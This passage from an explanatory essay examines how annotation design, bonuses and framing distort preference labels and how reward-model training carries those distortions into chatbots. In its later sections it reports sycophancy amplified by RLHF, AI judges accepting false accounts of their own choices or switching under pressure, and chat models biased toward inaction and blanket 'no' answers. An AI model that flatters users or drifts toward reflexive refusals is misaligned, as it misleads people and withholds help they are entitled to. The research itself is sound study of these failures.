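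A bonus for matching the majority can pay people to misreport their views. Suppose an annotator prefers reply B but thinks there is a probability p that the majority will choose A. If the bonus is b, choosing A earns her an average of p × b and choosing B earns (1 − p) × b, so:

expected gain from misreporting = (2p − 1) × b

Suppose a rater believes the answer is B but thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will choose A. If she gets a 5-cent bonus for matching the majority, choosing A earns her 3 cents more on average than choosing B, or $3 over 100 such items. She might still answer honestly despite the lower expected pay.

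A bonus can have a large effect on a reward model even if the majority verdict stays the same. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer reply A, 40 prefer B, and half of the 40 switch to A for the bonus. A's share rises to 80%, and its lead over B in the Bradley–Terry model grows from 0.41 points to 1.39. The developer would see higher agreement, and the model would learn a strong preference for A even though 40 of the annotators prefer B.

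A bonus for matching others can also reverse the verdict if people misjudge what others think. If 60 annotators find a comment harmless but nearly everyone expects the others to call it harmful, most of them could vote "harmful" and collect the bonus, and the result would seem to confirm their guess. In Wang and colleagues' image study, annotators expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, so annotators paid to match others might report more harm than they see. Unlike the visible votes discussed earlier, the bonus can influence annotators even when they never see anyone else's answer.

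Annotators who are rewarded for matching reference answers learn to give the company's view instead of their own. A detailed policy has much the same effect, but with rewards, people who disagree with the staff also lose money or work.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives because we lack direct evidence on how bonuses change moral labels. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, a bonus for the most accurate annotators made no difference, but that task had right answers. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial due to run until the end of December 2026, tests how survey payments and performance bonuses affect the number of bots and low-quality respondents, and how often human workers let a language model answer for them. Answers from language models are a particular problem for moral questions, because a developer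 who believes it is collecting people's values may be collecting another model's.

### Giving up money to train a fairer AI

Telling people that their answers will train an AI can change what they do even when no bonus depends on it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers because they seem unfair.

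Participants played 24 rounds as the person who accepts or rejects offers. Half the offers came from an AI and half supposedly came from another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and Treiman and colleagues classed $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. One group learned that its responses would train an AI that participants would face in a later session. On every round, this group, unlike the control group, also saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the offer was being used to train AI.

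The first experiment couldn't show whether people wanted a fair AI or just better offers for themselves in the later session, so the second added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. Treiman and colleagues chart the rejection rates without giving percentages, but the size of each effect can be estimated from their test statistics and group sizes. The table shows how much more each training group rejected offers than the control group did, in standard deviations.

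| Group | People in group | People in control | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: would face the AI themselves | 110 | 103 | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: would face the AI themselves | 127 | 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2: only others would face the AI | 107 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers in both experiments, whether they or strangers would face the AI, with no significant difference between the two cases. In the second experiment they also rejected more of the fair offers. The charts suggest that this increase came from the $4 offers, which still give the proposer more than half. Participants treated offers from the AI and from humans alike, so they weren't just punishing a machine.

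Participants who rejected unfair offers gave up real money, but very little. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if rejecting offers cost more.

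Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In one, they removed the webcam icon in case it made people feel watched, and the effect remained, as Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports. When the researchers invited participants back two or three days later and told them their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

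Treiman and colleagues interpret this persistence as a habit, but the first session lasted only about five minutes, which is a short time to form one. Participants may instead have remembered a rule such as "take nothing under $4", or the first session may have helped them decide what they thought was fair.

Disclosure also affects people only if they take it in. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let some participants consent to AI training and choose whether to read how the training would use their data. Most consented without reading, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, but they had chosen to read it and may have cared more about fairness from the start. In a second experiment, a detailed notice held people's attention no longer than a brief one and changed their behaviour about as much.

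### One trainer among many

Commercial annotators usually know that they are training an AI along with many other people. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested whether sharing the training with others makes people more selfish. In its games, one student, the dictator, repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with another student, who had no say. After 30 choices, a real algorithm learned from them and made a 31st, which counted for about half the total payment. A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), varied whom the algorithm's choice would affect. Both papers used the same 34 dictators as their baseline.

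| What the dictator's choices trained | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when they hurt the other player |
|---|---|---|
| An AI deciding for the dictator's own pair (baseline) | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| An AI deciding only for another pair | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| An AI deciding for the dictator's own pair and a future pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, with the dictator also paid half of what the future dictator gets | 73.0% | 73.0% |
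| The same, with a 50% chance of being paid half of what the future receiver gets instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| An AI trained by two dictators | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| An AI trained by 100 dictators | 79.2% | 80.3% |

Dictators were no more generous when their choices also trained an AI that would affect strangers. This suggests that it matters little whether the AI will decide for them or for someone else, as Treiman and colleagues also found. The comparison doesn't test the effect of knowing that one is training an AI, because every dictator, including those in the baseline group, knew that an algorithm was learning from them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the ultimatum games.

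Dictators showed concern for future players only when they themselves might end up in the weaker position. Self-interest can't fully explain this, because someone who cared only about money would still have made the selfish choice in 80% of those games.

Sharing the training had the opposite effect. Dictators were about seven points more selfish when one other person also trained the AI, and about nine points more selfish when 99 others did. Reduced influence over their own future payment doesn't seem to explain this, since dictators who trained an AI only for another pair had no such influence and behaved like the baseline group. In a later article, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) conclude that large datasets give people an excuse to feel less responsible. Each group had only 29 to 34 dictators, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

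Annotators who compare chatbot replies rarely have a selfish option of this kind. The closest equivalent, which none of these experiments tested, is saving effort, for example by skimming a long reply about self-harm because thousands of other people are labelling too.

### A distorted answer or a considered one?

Participants who reject a $2 offer may be deciding whether to take the money themselves or whether an AI should learn that such an offer is acceptable. Someone can consistently take $2 herself but not want an AI to learn that the offer is acceptable, because what the AI learns will affect everyone who deals with it. If participants were deciding what the AI should learn, their rejections express a considered view of how it should act, and their everyday behaviour would be a poor guide to that view. If the mention of training only made them want to look principled, the rejections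 misrepresent what they think.

The evidence doesn't settle what motivated participants, and the researchers didn't ask them. Wouter Kool, a co-author, told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following an impulse to refuse unfair offers. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, people rejected unfair offers at similar rates even when they knew that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. That result supports Kool, because a wish to protect future players can't easily explain it.

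Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate impulse from deliberation by reversing the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers that participants or other people would make later. Participants who expected to make those offers themselves could gain twice by accepting unfair splits, since they would keep the money now and teach the AI to accept their low offers later. People still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign of intuition. But this assumes that people who deliberate will try to make the most money. Someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI shouldn't accept unfair treatment would also have rejected the offers.

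It is also unclear what participants thought the AI would learn from a rejection. In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues didn't explain how the AI would learn. An AI that tries to earn as much as possible would learn from rejections to make better offers, but one that copies people's responses would learn to reject offers.

A developer's choice of answers should depend partly on what the AI is for. If the AI will predict which offers people accept, the developer needs the choices people make when no AI is learning from them. The developer has more reason to use the choices people make as teachers when deciding which offers an AI ought to make. But good intentions could backfire. Lauren Treiman told Government Technology that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, and the car could then be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where other drivers often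 run short yellow lights.

People who know that an AI will learn from them can try to make it what they want, and not all of them want it to be fairer. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

A developer that combines several sources of feedback may be mixing answers to two different questions. Paid annotators usually know that they are teaching a model, but a user who presses thumbs-down may not, because she may have clicked through the consent notice without reading it. If annotators and users disagree about a reply, they may hold different values, or the annotators may be judging what the chatbot should say to everyone while the users are judging whether it helped them.

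## Do shifted judgments survive training and change what a model does?

Training can remove an interface effect, pass it on at roughly its original size, or enlarge it. The result depends a lot on whether the effect pushes answers in one direction and on how hard the developer trains the model to earn high scores. This follows from fairly simple arithmetic, and the results of experiments in which researchers deliberately altered preference labels are mostly consistent with it.

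### From annotators' answers to the model's replies

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and a change to the screen, such as a pre-selected answer, raises this to 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

score gap = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the share of annotators who choose A. The new screen more than doubles the gap, from 0.41 to 0.85.

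The developer next trains the language model to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the two, the result is:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(score gap/β)

β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can give only these two replies and starts out equally likely to give either. With β = 0.5, the odds of A are 2.25 to 1 under the old screen and 5.44 to 1 under the new one, so A's share of the replies goes from 69% to 84%. A ten-point shift among annotators has become a fifteen-point shift in the model's behaviour.

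| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model gives A exactly as often as annotators choose it. A weaker penalty pushes the model towards giving only the majority's favourite. The same ten-point shift then has little effect because the model was already giving A 98% of the time, but a four-point shift in annotators' choices that crosses 50% changes how often the model gives A by 38 points. Interface effects therefore matter most on questions that split people almost evenly, as many moral questions do.

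The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives A only 1% of the time before training, the ten-point shift raises A's final share from about 2% to 5% (with β = 0.5). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general result that training changes a behaviour very little when the starting model almost always or almost never shows it.

A screen may also influence only some of the annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same arithmetic to the hypothesis that stressful working conditions change raters' preferences, for which they have no data yet. If a fifth of the answers shift by 15 points, overall support moves by three points, say from 50% to 53%. That produces a score gap of 0.12, and with β = 0.5 the model would give A 56% of the time.

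Some consistent shifts disappear in training, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores. If a screen makes annotators equally harsh towards every reply, their choices between replies stay the same. A classifier trained to label single items as harmful or harmless would learn that harshness, but a chatbot trained on comparisons wouldn't. To change the chatbot, the screen has to make annotators harsher towards one kind of reply than another, for example harsher towards refusals than towards answers.

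### Random flips and Wu's experiment

If annotators randomly press the wrong button in a fraction e of cases, support for A changes from p to p(1 − 2e) + e. With 10% of answers flipped, 60% support becomes 58%, and with 30% flipped, it becomes 54%. A keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the answers are flipped. The score gap shrinks, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point, much as it would under a stronger penalty.

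Suppose a share d of A's supporters switch to B and nobody switches the other way. Support for A falls from p to p(1 − d), and A loses its majority once d exceeds 1 − 0.5/p. That takes 17% of A's supporters if A starts at 60%, but fewer than 4% if it starts at 52%.

Wu took 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data and randomly reversed the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on another 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

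Flips barely changed accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and 4.5 points at 30%. The reward margin, the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies, fell much faster, halving at 16% flips for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma.

The flip formula explains most of this. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and random flips don't change that unless they reach half the labels, but they do shrink the gap between the scores. If 90% of people prefer one reply, the formula predicts that the gap halves when 19% of labels are flipped. If 70% prefer it, the gap halves at 24%. One of Wu's two figures is below that range and the other is above it.

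A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the damage. Accuracy is an even weaker check when the test labels come from the same interface and share its bias.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa changed its verdict on 40% of the test pairs, nearly as many as the 44% it changed when half of all labels were random flips. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. Wu's explanation is that close calls, the pairs with small gaps, supply most of what a reward model learns. People's answers are also least stable on close calls, so a small change in the interface is more likely to alter them.

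As the labels got worse, the reward models relied more on superficial features. For DeBERTa, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Wu tested whether the damage affects the replies users get by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies and a reward model picks one. The language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored every pick. When that reward model also made the picks, the average score rose by 0.335. The picks made by the reward model trained with 50% of labels flipped scored no better than chance. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer relying on them would have seen steady progress.

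This comparison is biased towards the clean reward model, which was used to score replies it had itself selected, and no realistic interface scrambles half the labels. The original labels were noisy too, since Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on only about 63% of them. The bigger limitation for studying interface effects is that uniform flips don't favour any kind of reply. The experiment therefore shows how well reward models work despite careless labelling, but it is much weaker evidence about an interface that consistently favours one kind of reply.

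### Shifts that researchers planted

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed directional shifts through reinforcement learning in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They trained several versions of a reward model on the same pairs of replies, changing only the labels. One version might value headings and bold text more than the original did, and another less. A placebo version kept the original's preferences. After fixing their predictions, they trained a small language model against each version from six starting points, for 54 runs in all.

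The predictions used a simple rule. Among replies to the same prompt, if those with more headings are the ones whose scores went up, the model should start using more headings. For the six altered reward models in the main analysis, the rule gave the correct direction in all 20 cases where it made a consistent prediction, and explained 82% of the size of the changes. (Two other versions made replies run on to the length limit, and the team excluded them under a rule it had set in advance.)

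The shifts also spread to behaviour that nobody had targeted. Reply length changed along with the formatting, and a prediction based only on the planted preferences explained 7% of that change. The rule based on scores explained 84%, because it took into account that longer replies with headings were also scoring higher. Something similar could happen with moral content. If a screen led annotators to favour replies with warnings, and such replies tend to be more timid in other ways, training could make the chatbot more timid in general.

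In separate runs with different penalty strengths, the response levelled off at about half what the formula implies. The jump from 69% to 84% is therefore better treated as an ideal case than a forecast. Wang and colleagues studied formatting and length in one small model, and nobody knows whether moral behaviour responds as regularly.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is closer to a moral failing, and here the bias probably comes from real annotators. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers picked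 the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts. They didn't trace the scores back to particular annotators' answers, so some of the bias may have come from elsewhere.

Their mathematics also shows that a shift can change the direction of training without changing any majority. When training moves the model only slightly, the direction depends on the average score gap, and lopsided verdicts produce much larger gaps than narrow ones. Suppose annotators compare one flattering reply with ten honest replies, which the model is equally likely to give. The flattering reply wins nine comparisons with 55% of the votes and loses the tenth with 5%. The average gap is −0.11, so training moves the model away from flattery. If a different screen raises the flattering reply's share in the tenth comparison to 20%,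 the average becomes +0.04 and training moves the model towards flattery. The flattering reply still loses that comparison by four to one, so developers who check only which reply wins would see no difference.

Shapira and colleagues also offer an untested conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts, as in Anthropic's early set-up, are more likely to reward agreement because they share any misconceptions in those prompts. If so, having someone else judge the replies should produce a less sycophantic model.

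The design of the reward model can limit which shifts in judgment it learns. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score replies on a written list of criteria. This makes them less able to learn a bias that the list doesn't cover, though they can still learn one that it does. When the researchers fitted such a model to the preferences of an AI rater working from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because the weight was visible, a developer could constrain it so that it can't be positive.

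### Combining and recoding the answers

Developers can also enlarge or erase a shift when they combine several people's answers. Suppose a change in the interface raises the share of people who prefer A from 60% to 70%. If developers keep every vote, the training data preserves the ten-point shift. If they ask five people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, A wins 68.3% of the time before the change and 83.7% after it, a shift of about fifteen points. With thousands of people per pair, A would win almost every time in both cases and the shift would vanish. But with that many people, a shift from 48% to 52% would reverse nearly every label.

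Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested such choices on real ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and told them their answers would help train future models. Each participant rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that a reply was toxic, emotionally aware, helpful and so on. Each of the 1,761 replies had about three raters, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the replies.

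The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways and used DPO to train seven open language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 replies, human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the models before DPO, averaged over all seven models.

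| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, recoded to three points | 0.225 |
| All ratings, recoded to agree or disagree | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

How the developer processed the ratings affected the models' toxicity more than whether women or men had given them. Reducing the rating scale from five points to two made the toxicity result 0.044 worse, and replacing all ratings with a majority vote made it 0.084 worse. Models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, although the men in the study had noticeably lower odds of calling a reply toxic.

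That comparison doesn't show that the answer options on the screen matter more than the choice of annotators, because every participant used the same five-point scale. The researchers made the other two scales afterwards by merging categories, and for the two-point version they deleted everyone who had answered "neutral". If those participants had seen only "agree" and "disagree", they would have had to choose one, and we don't know which they would have chosen. The extended version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that merging categories may not preserve what people meant, and recommends collecting answers on each scale directly. The study tested the effect of processing the same answers differently, and the effect of showing people different scales could be larger or smaller.

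With about three raters and five possible answers, majority voting often produces no majority. When two raters disagreed, or three gave three different answers, Ali and colleagues broke the tie at random. Their majority vote was therefore often the same as picking one person's rating, which probably explains why the two methods did about equally well. A majority vote among many raters choosing between two replies could give quite different results. Unanimity did worst, but it also left only about 15% of the replies to learn from. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging also leaves a single rating per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

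Ali and colleagues describe keeping disagreement among raters as good for both safety and inclusion, but they measured the models' toxicity, and a larger fall in toxicity does not mean that a model reflects its raters better. A model could become less toxic than most raters wanted.

The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by only 0.020 using the same ratings. An interface effect that changes one company's model could therefore barely change another's if it is trained with a different method.

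### Asking for the better reply or the worse one

Many developers ask annotators which reply is better. Others ask which is worse, as Anthropic did in its red-teaming task, and can then reverse the answers for training. Reversing them assumes that "best" and "worst" are opposite ends of one scale.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" They then did the same for the worst thing ever. Many words scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including evasive answers such as "depends", so the models did not treat the questions as simple opposites.

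The wording also changed which words the reward models distinguished most finely. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more finely between pleasant words than between unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues compare this to people who look for strengths when choosing an option and for drawbacks when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators only for the better reply may leave reward models poor at telling a bad reply from a terrible one, the distinction developers need to prevent harm.

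The suggestion is plausible but untested. The researchers changed only the question put to the reward model, after the annotators had finished their work. A simpler explanation is that reward models distinguish more finely between suitable answers than unsuitable ones, and unpleasant words suit a question about the worst thing. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary chatbot replies. A proper test would require asking one group of annotators to pick the better reply and another to pick the worse one, then comparing the reward models trained on each group's choices.

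### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned annotators to different interfaces, trained a language model on each group's answers and compared how the models behave. Kern and colleagues varied the layout annotators saw, and Balagopalan and colleagues compared factual with rule-based questions, but both trained only models that sort text or images into categories.

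Such an experiment would need at least two groups using the same interface, because models trained on different people's answers will differ somewhat even if the interface has no effect. It would also need several training runs per group, which is expensive. Wang and colleagues' forecasting method might make it cheaper. A developer could train one reward model on each group's answers, have the current chatbot write about 16 replies to each prompt, and score them with both reward models. If one reward model favours refusals more than the other does, training on it should produce more refusals. The team lists refusals among the behaviours the method could check, but has so far tested it only on formatting and length.

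## Do AI raters avoid the effects seen in human annotators?

A language model doesn't get tired of reading hate speech or work for a bonus, so developers who distrust human labels have a reason besides cost to use one as a rater. But whoever writes the prompt still has to define "harmful", name the options, decide which reply comes first, set a scale, and choose whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. A designer makes the same choices for a human annotator's screen.

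Small changes to a prompt can change a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views didn't hold up, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results. The order of the options matters too, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asked models to pick the worse of two wrongs, presented every pair in both orders.

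### Twelve ways to ask about the same tweets

Kern and colleagues had left open whether language models would react to layout as their human annotators did. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models and varied three features of the task:

- The prompt asked about offensive language first, about hate speech first, or about each in a separate call.
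- It showed one tweet or a batch of six.
- It asked for labels alone, or for labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

All twelve designs used the same definitions. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question.

The researchers measured agreement with two versions of a statistic called kappa. Fleiss' kappa compared the three runs of one design, and Cohen's kappa compared two designs. Both correct for agreement by luck:

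kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The median kappa was 0.91 within a design and 0.76 across designs. If a model labels 30% of tweets as hate speech each time, two sets of its labels would match on 58% of tweets by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). In that case, a kappa of 0.91 means they match on about 96% of tweets, and 0.76 means about 90%. The real difference is probably a little larger, because the comparison across designs used each design's most common answer over three runs, which removes some random variation.

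| Model | Average kappa, repeated runs | Average kappa, different designs | Tweets whose hate-speech label changed between designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 21.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 29.5% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 35.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 72.1% |

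Repeating a run doesn't reveal how much the labels depend on the design, because the second run uses the same design and reproduces whatever shift it causes. Llama 4 was the most repeatable of the seven models, yet 31% of its hate-speech labels depended on the design.

The share of tweets labelled hate speech also varied, from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on the model and the design. Batching lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a developer can't correct for batching with one standard adjustment.

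Reiter and colleagues call this variation instrument uncertainty. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of hate speech is ±1.7 points. Including variation between runs barely changes it, but adding variation between designs raises it to ±11.4 points, and adding the choice of model raises it to ±17.7. With all of these included, the total variance is 110.6 times the sampling variance for hate speech and 76.7 times for offensive language. Without the choice of model, the multiple for hate speech falls to 45.5.

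### Are models more sensitive than people?

Layout changed the models' totals more than it had changed those of the human annotators who labelled these tweets. The standard deviation across the five human layouts was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 5.6 and 5.7 across all twelve AI designs. No human layout asked for confidence scores, so it is fairer to compare only the six AI designs that didn't either. Their standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. This comparison is still imperfect, because the AI designs included batches of six and the human layouts didn't.

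At the level of individual labels, however, the human majority labels for hate speech agreed far less across layouts (0.48 to 0.60 on a similar scale) than the models' labels did across designs, partly because different people used each layout. When a model's labels do change between designs, they more often change in the same direction than human labels do.

Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 6.0 points for people, but raised it by 2.7 points for models when the offensive-language question came first. A pilot with human annotators therefore can't show which prompt is safe for a model.

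### Can confidence scores find the fragile labels?

Reiter and colleagues argue that keeping only the labels a model reports with high confidence can't replace comparing designs. Stated confidence was a better guide to how often a model agreed with its own other answers than to how often it agreed with an individual human. It differed from the first rate by about 5 to 10 points on average, and from the second by 16 to 22.

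The confidence score also depends on the task design. Showing tweets in batches lowered average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so a tweet that passes a fixed cutoff when shown alone could fail it in a batch. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

The study's data support the use of confidence scores somewhat more than its conclusion does. When a tweet whose label changed between designs was compared with one whose label didn't, the first had lower average confidence 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the question, versus the 50% expected by chance. Confidence scores can therefore help a developer find tweets to check, but they don't show how much the total would change under another design.

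### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other reply

People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice, so Wu tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had chosen it.

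The models had an advantage over the human workers because their first answer stayed in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the letter it had chosen was still in the conversation. Six models almost always caught the error in both versions. Wu infers that some models had been checking the claim against their earlier explanation, while others checked it against the replies.

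Explicit pressure made models switch their choice much more often than a false report did. Wu named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Switching isn't necessarily a mistake when two replies are close, and Wu didn't put people under the same pressure. When an AI rater gets one prompt and returns one label, nobody challenges its choice. The result matters more where raters debate each other, or where the prompt includes somebody's opinion of the replies.

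### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' moral advice with people's answers. In its first study, which used 22 dilemmas and 285 Americans, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, in dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

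The models also favoured the word "no". Suppose someone hates a job that helps many people. A rater who favours inaction would answer no to "Do you quit?" and yes to "Do you stay?", while a rater who favours "no" would give that answer to both, advising the person to stay in the first case and quit in the second. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between yes and no was 4.6 points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

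When rating replies rule by rule, an AI rater that leans towards "no" would let too many replies through if asked "Does this reply break the rule?" and reject too many if asked "Does this reply follow the rule?" Human workers gave much the same results with either wording in Balagopalan and colleagues' study, so a developer couldn't detect this bias from human data. Asking the rater to choose between two replies avoids the problem, though the order of the replies could still affect its choice.

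The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat showed both biases. The version without that tuning didn't, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, so fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence". It also can't show which part of chat tuning is responsible, because that tuning combines written examples, people's preferences and company policy. If human preferences are part of the cause, an AI rater could pass an effect of earlier annotation on to the next model.

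### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested thirteen models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's permission to end its suffering. In the second, the friend is about to do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers no both to giving permission and to objecting lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The models answered no to both versions in 6% to 55% of dilemmas, and the larger model did so less often in all three families they compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models, did so in 18%.

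These rates are higher than ordinary dilemmas would produce, because the researchers selected cases likely to expose the bias. In every case, "no" means leaving things alone, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no".

The researchers then tried four other prompts on eight of the models. The table shows the average results.

| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both versions |
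|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the last two prompts backfired because the model settled on an answer early and then justified it. The two helpful prompts also made models intervene in both versions more often, so part of the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another. The averages also obscure failures in individual models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of double refusals rose from 49% to 90% when it was asked for a principle first.

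### Do newer models and longer reasoning help?

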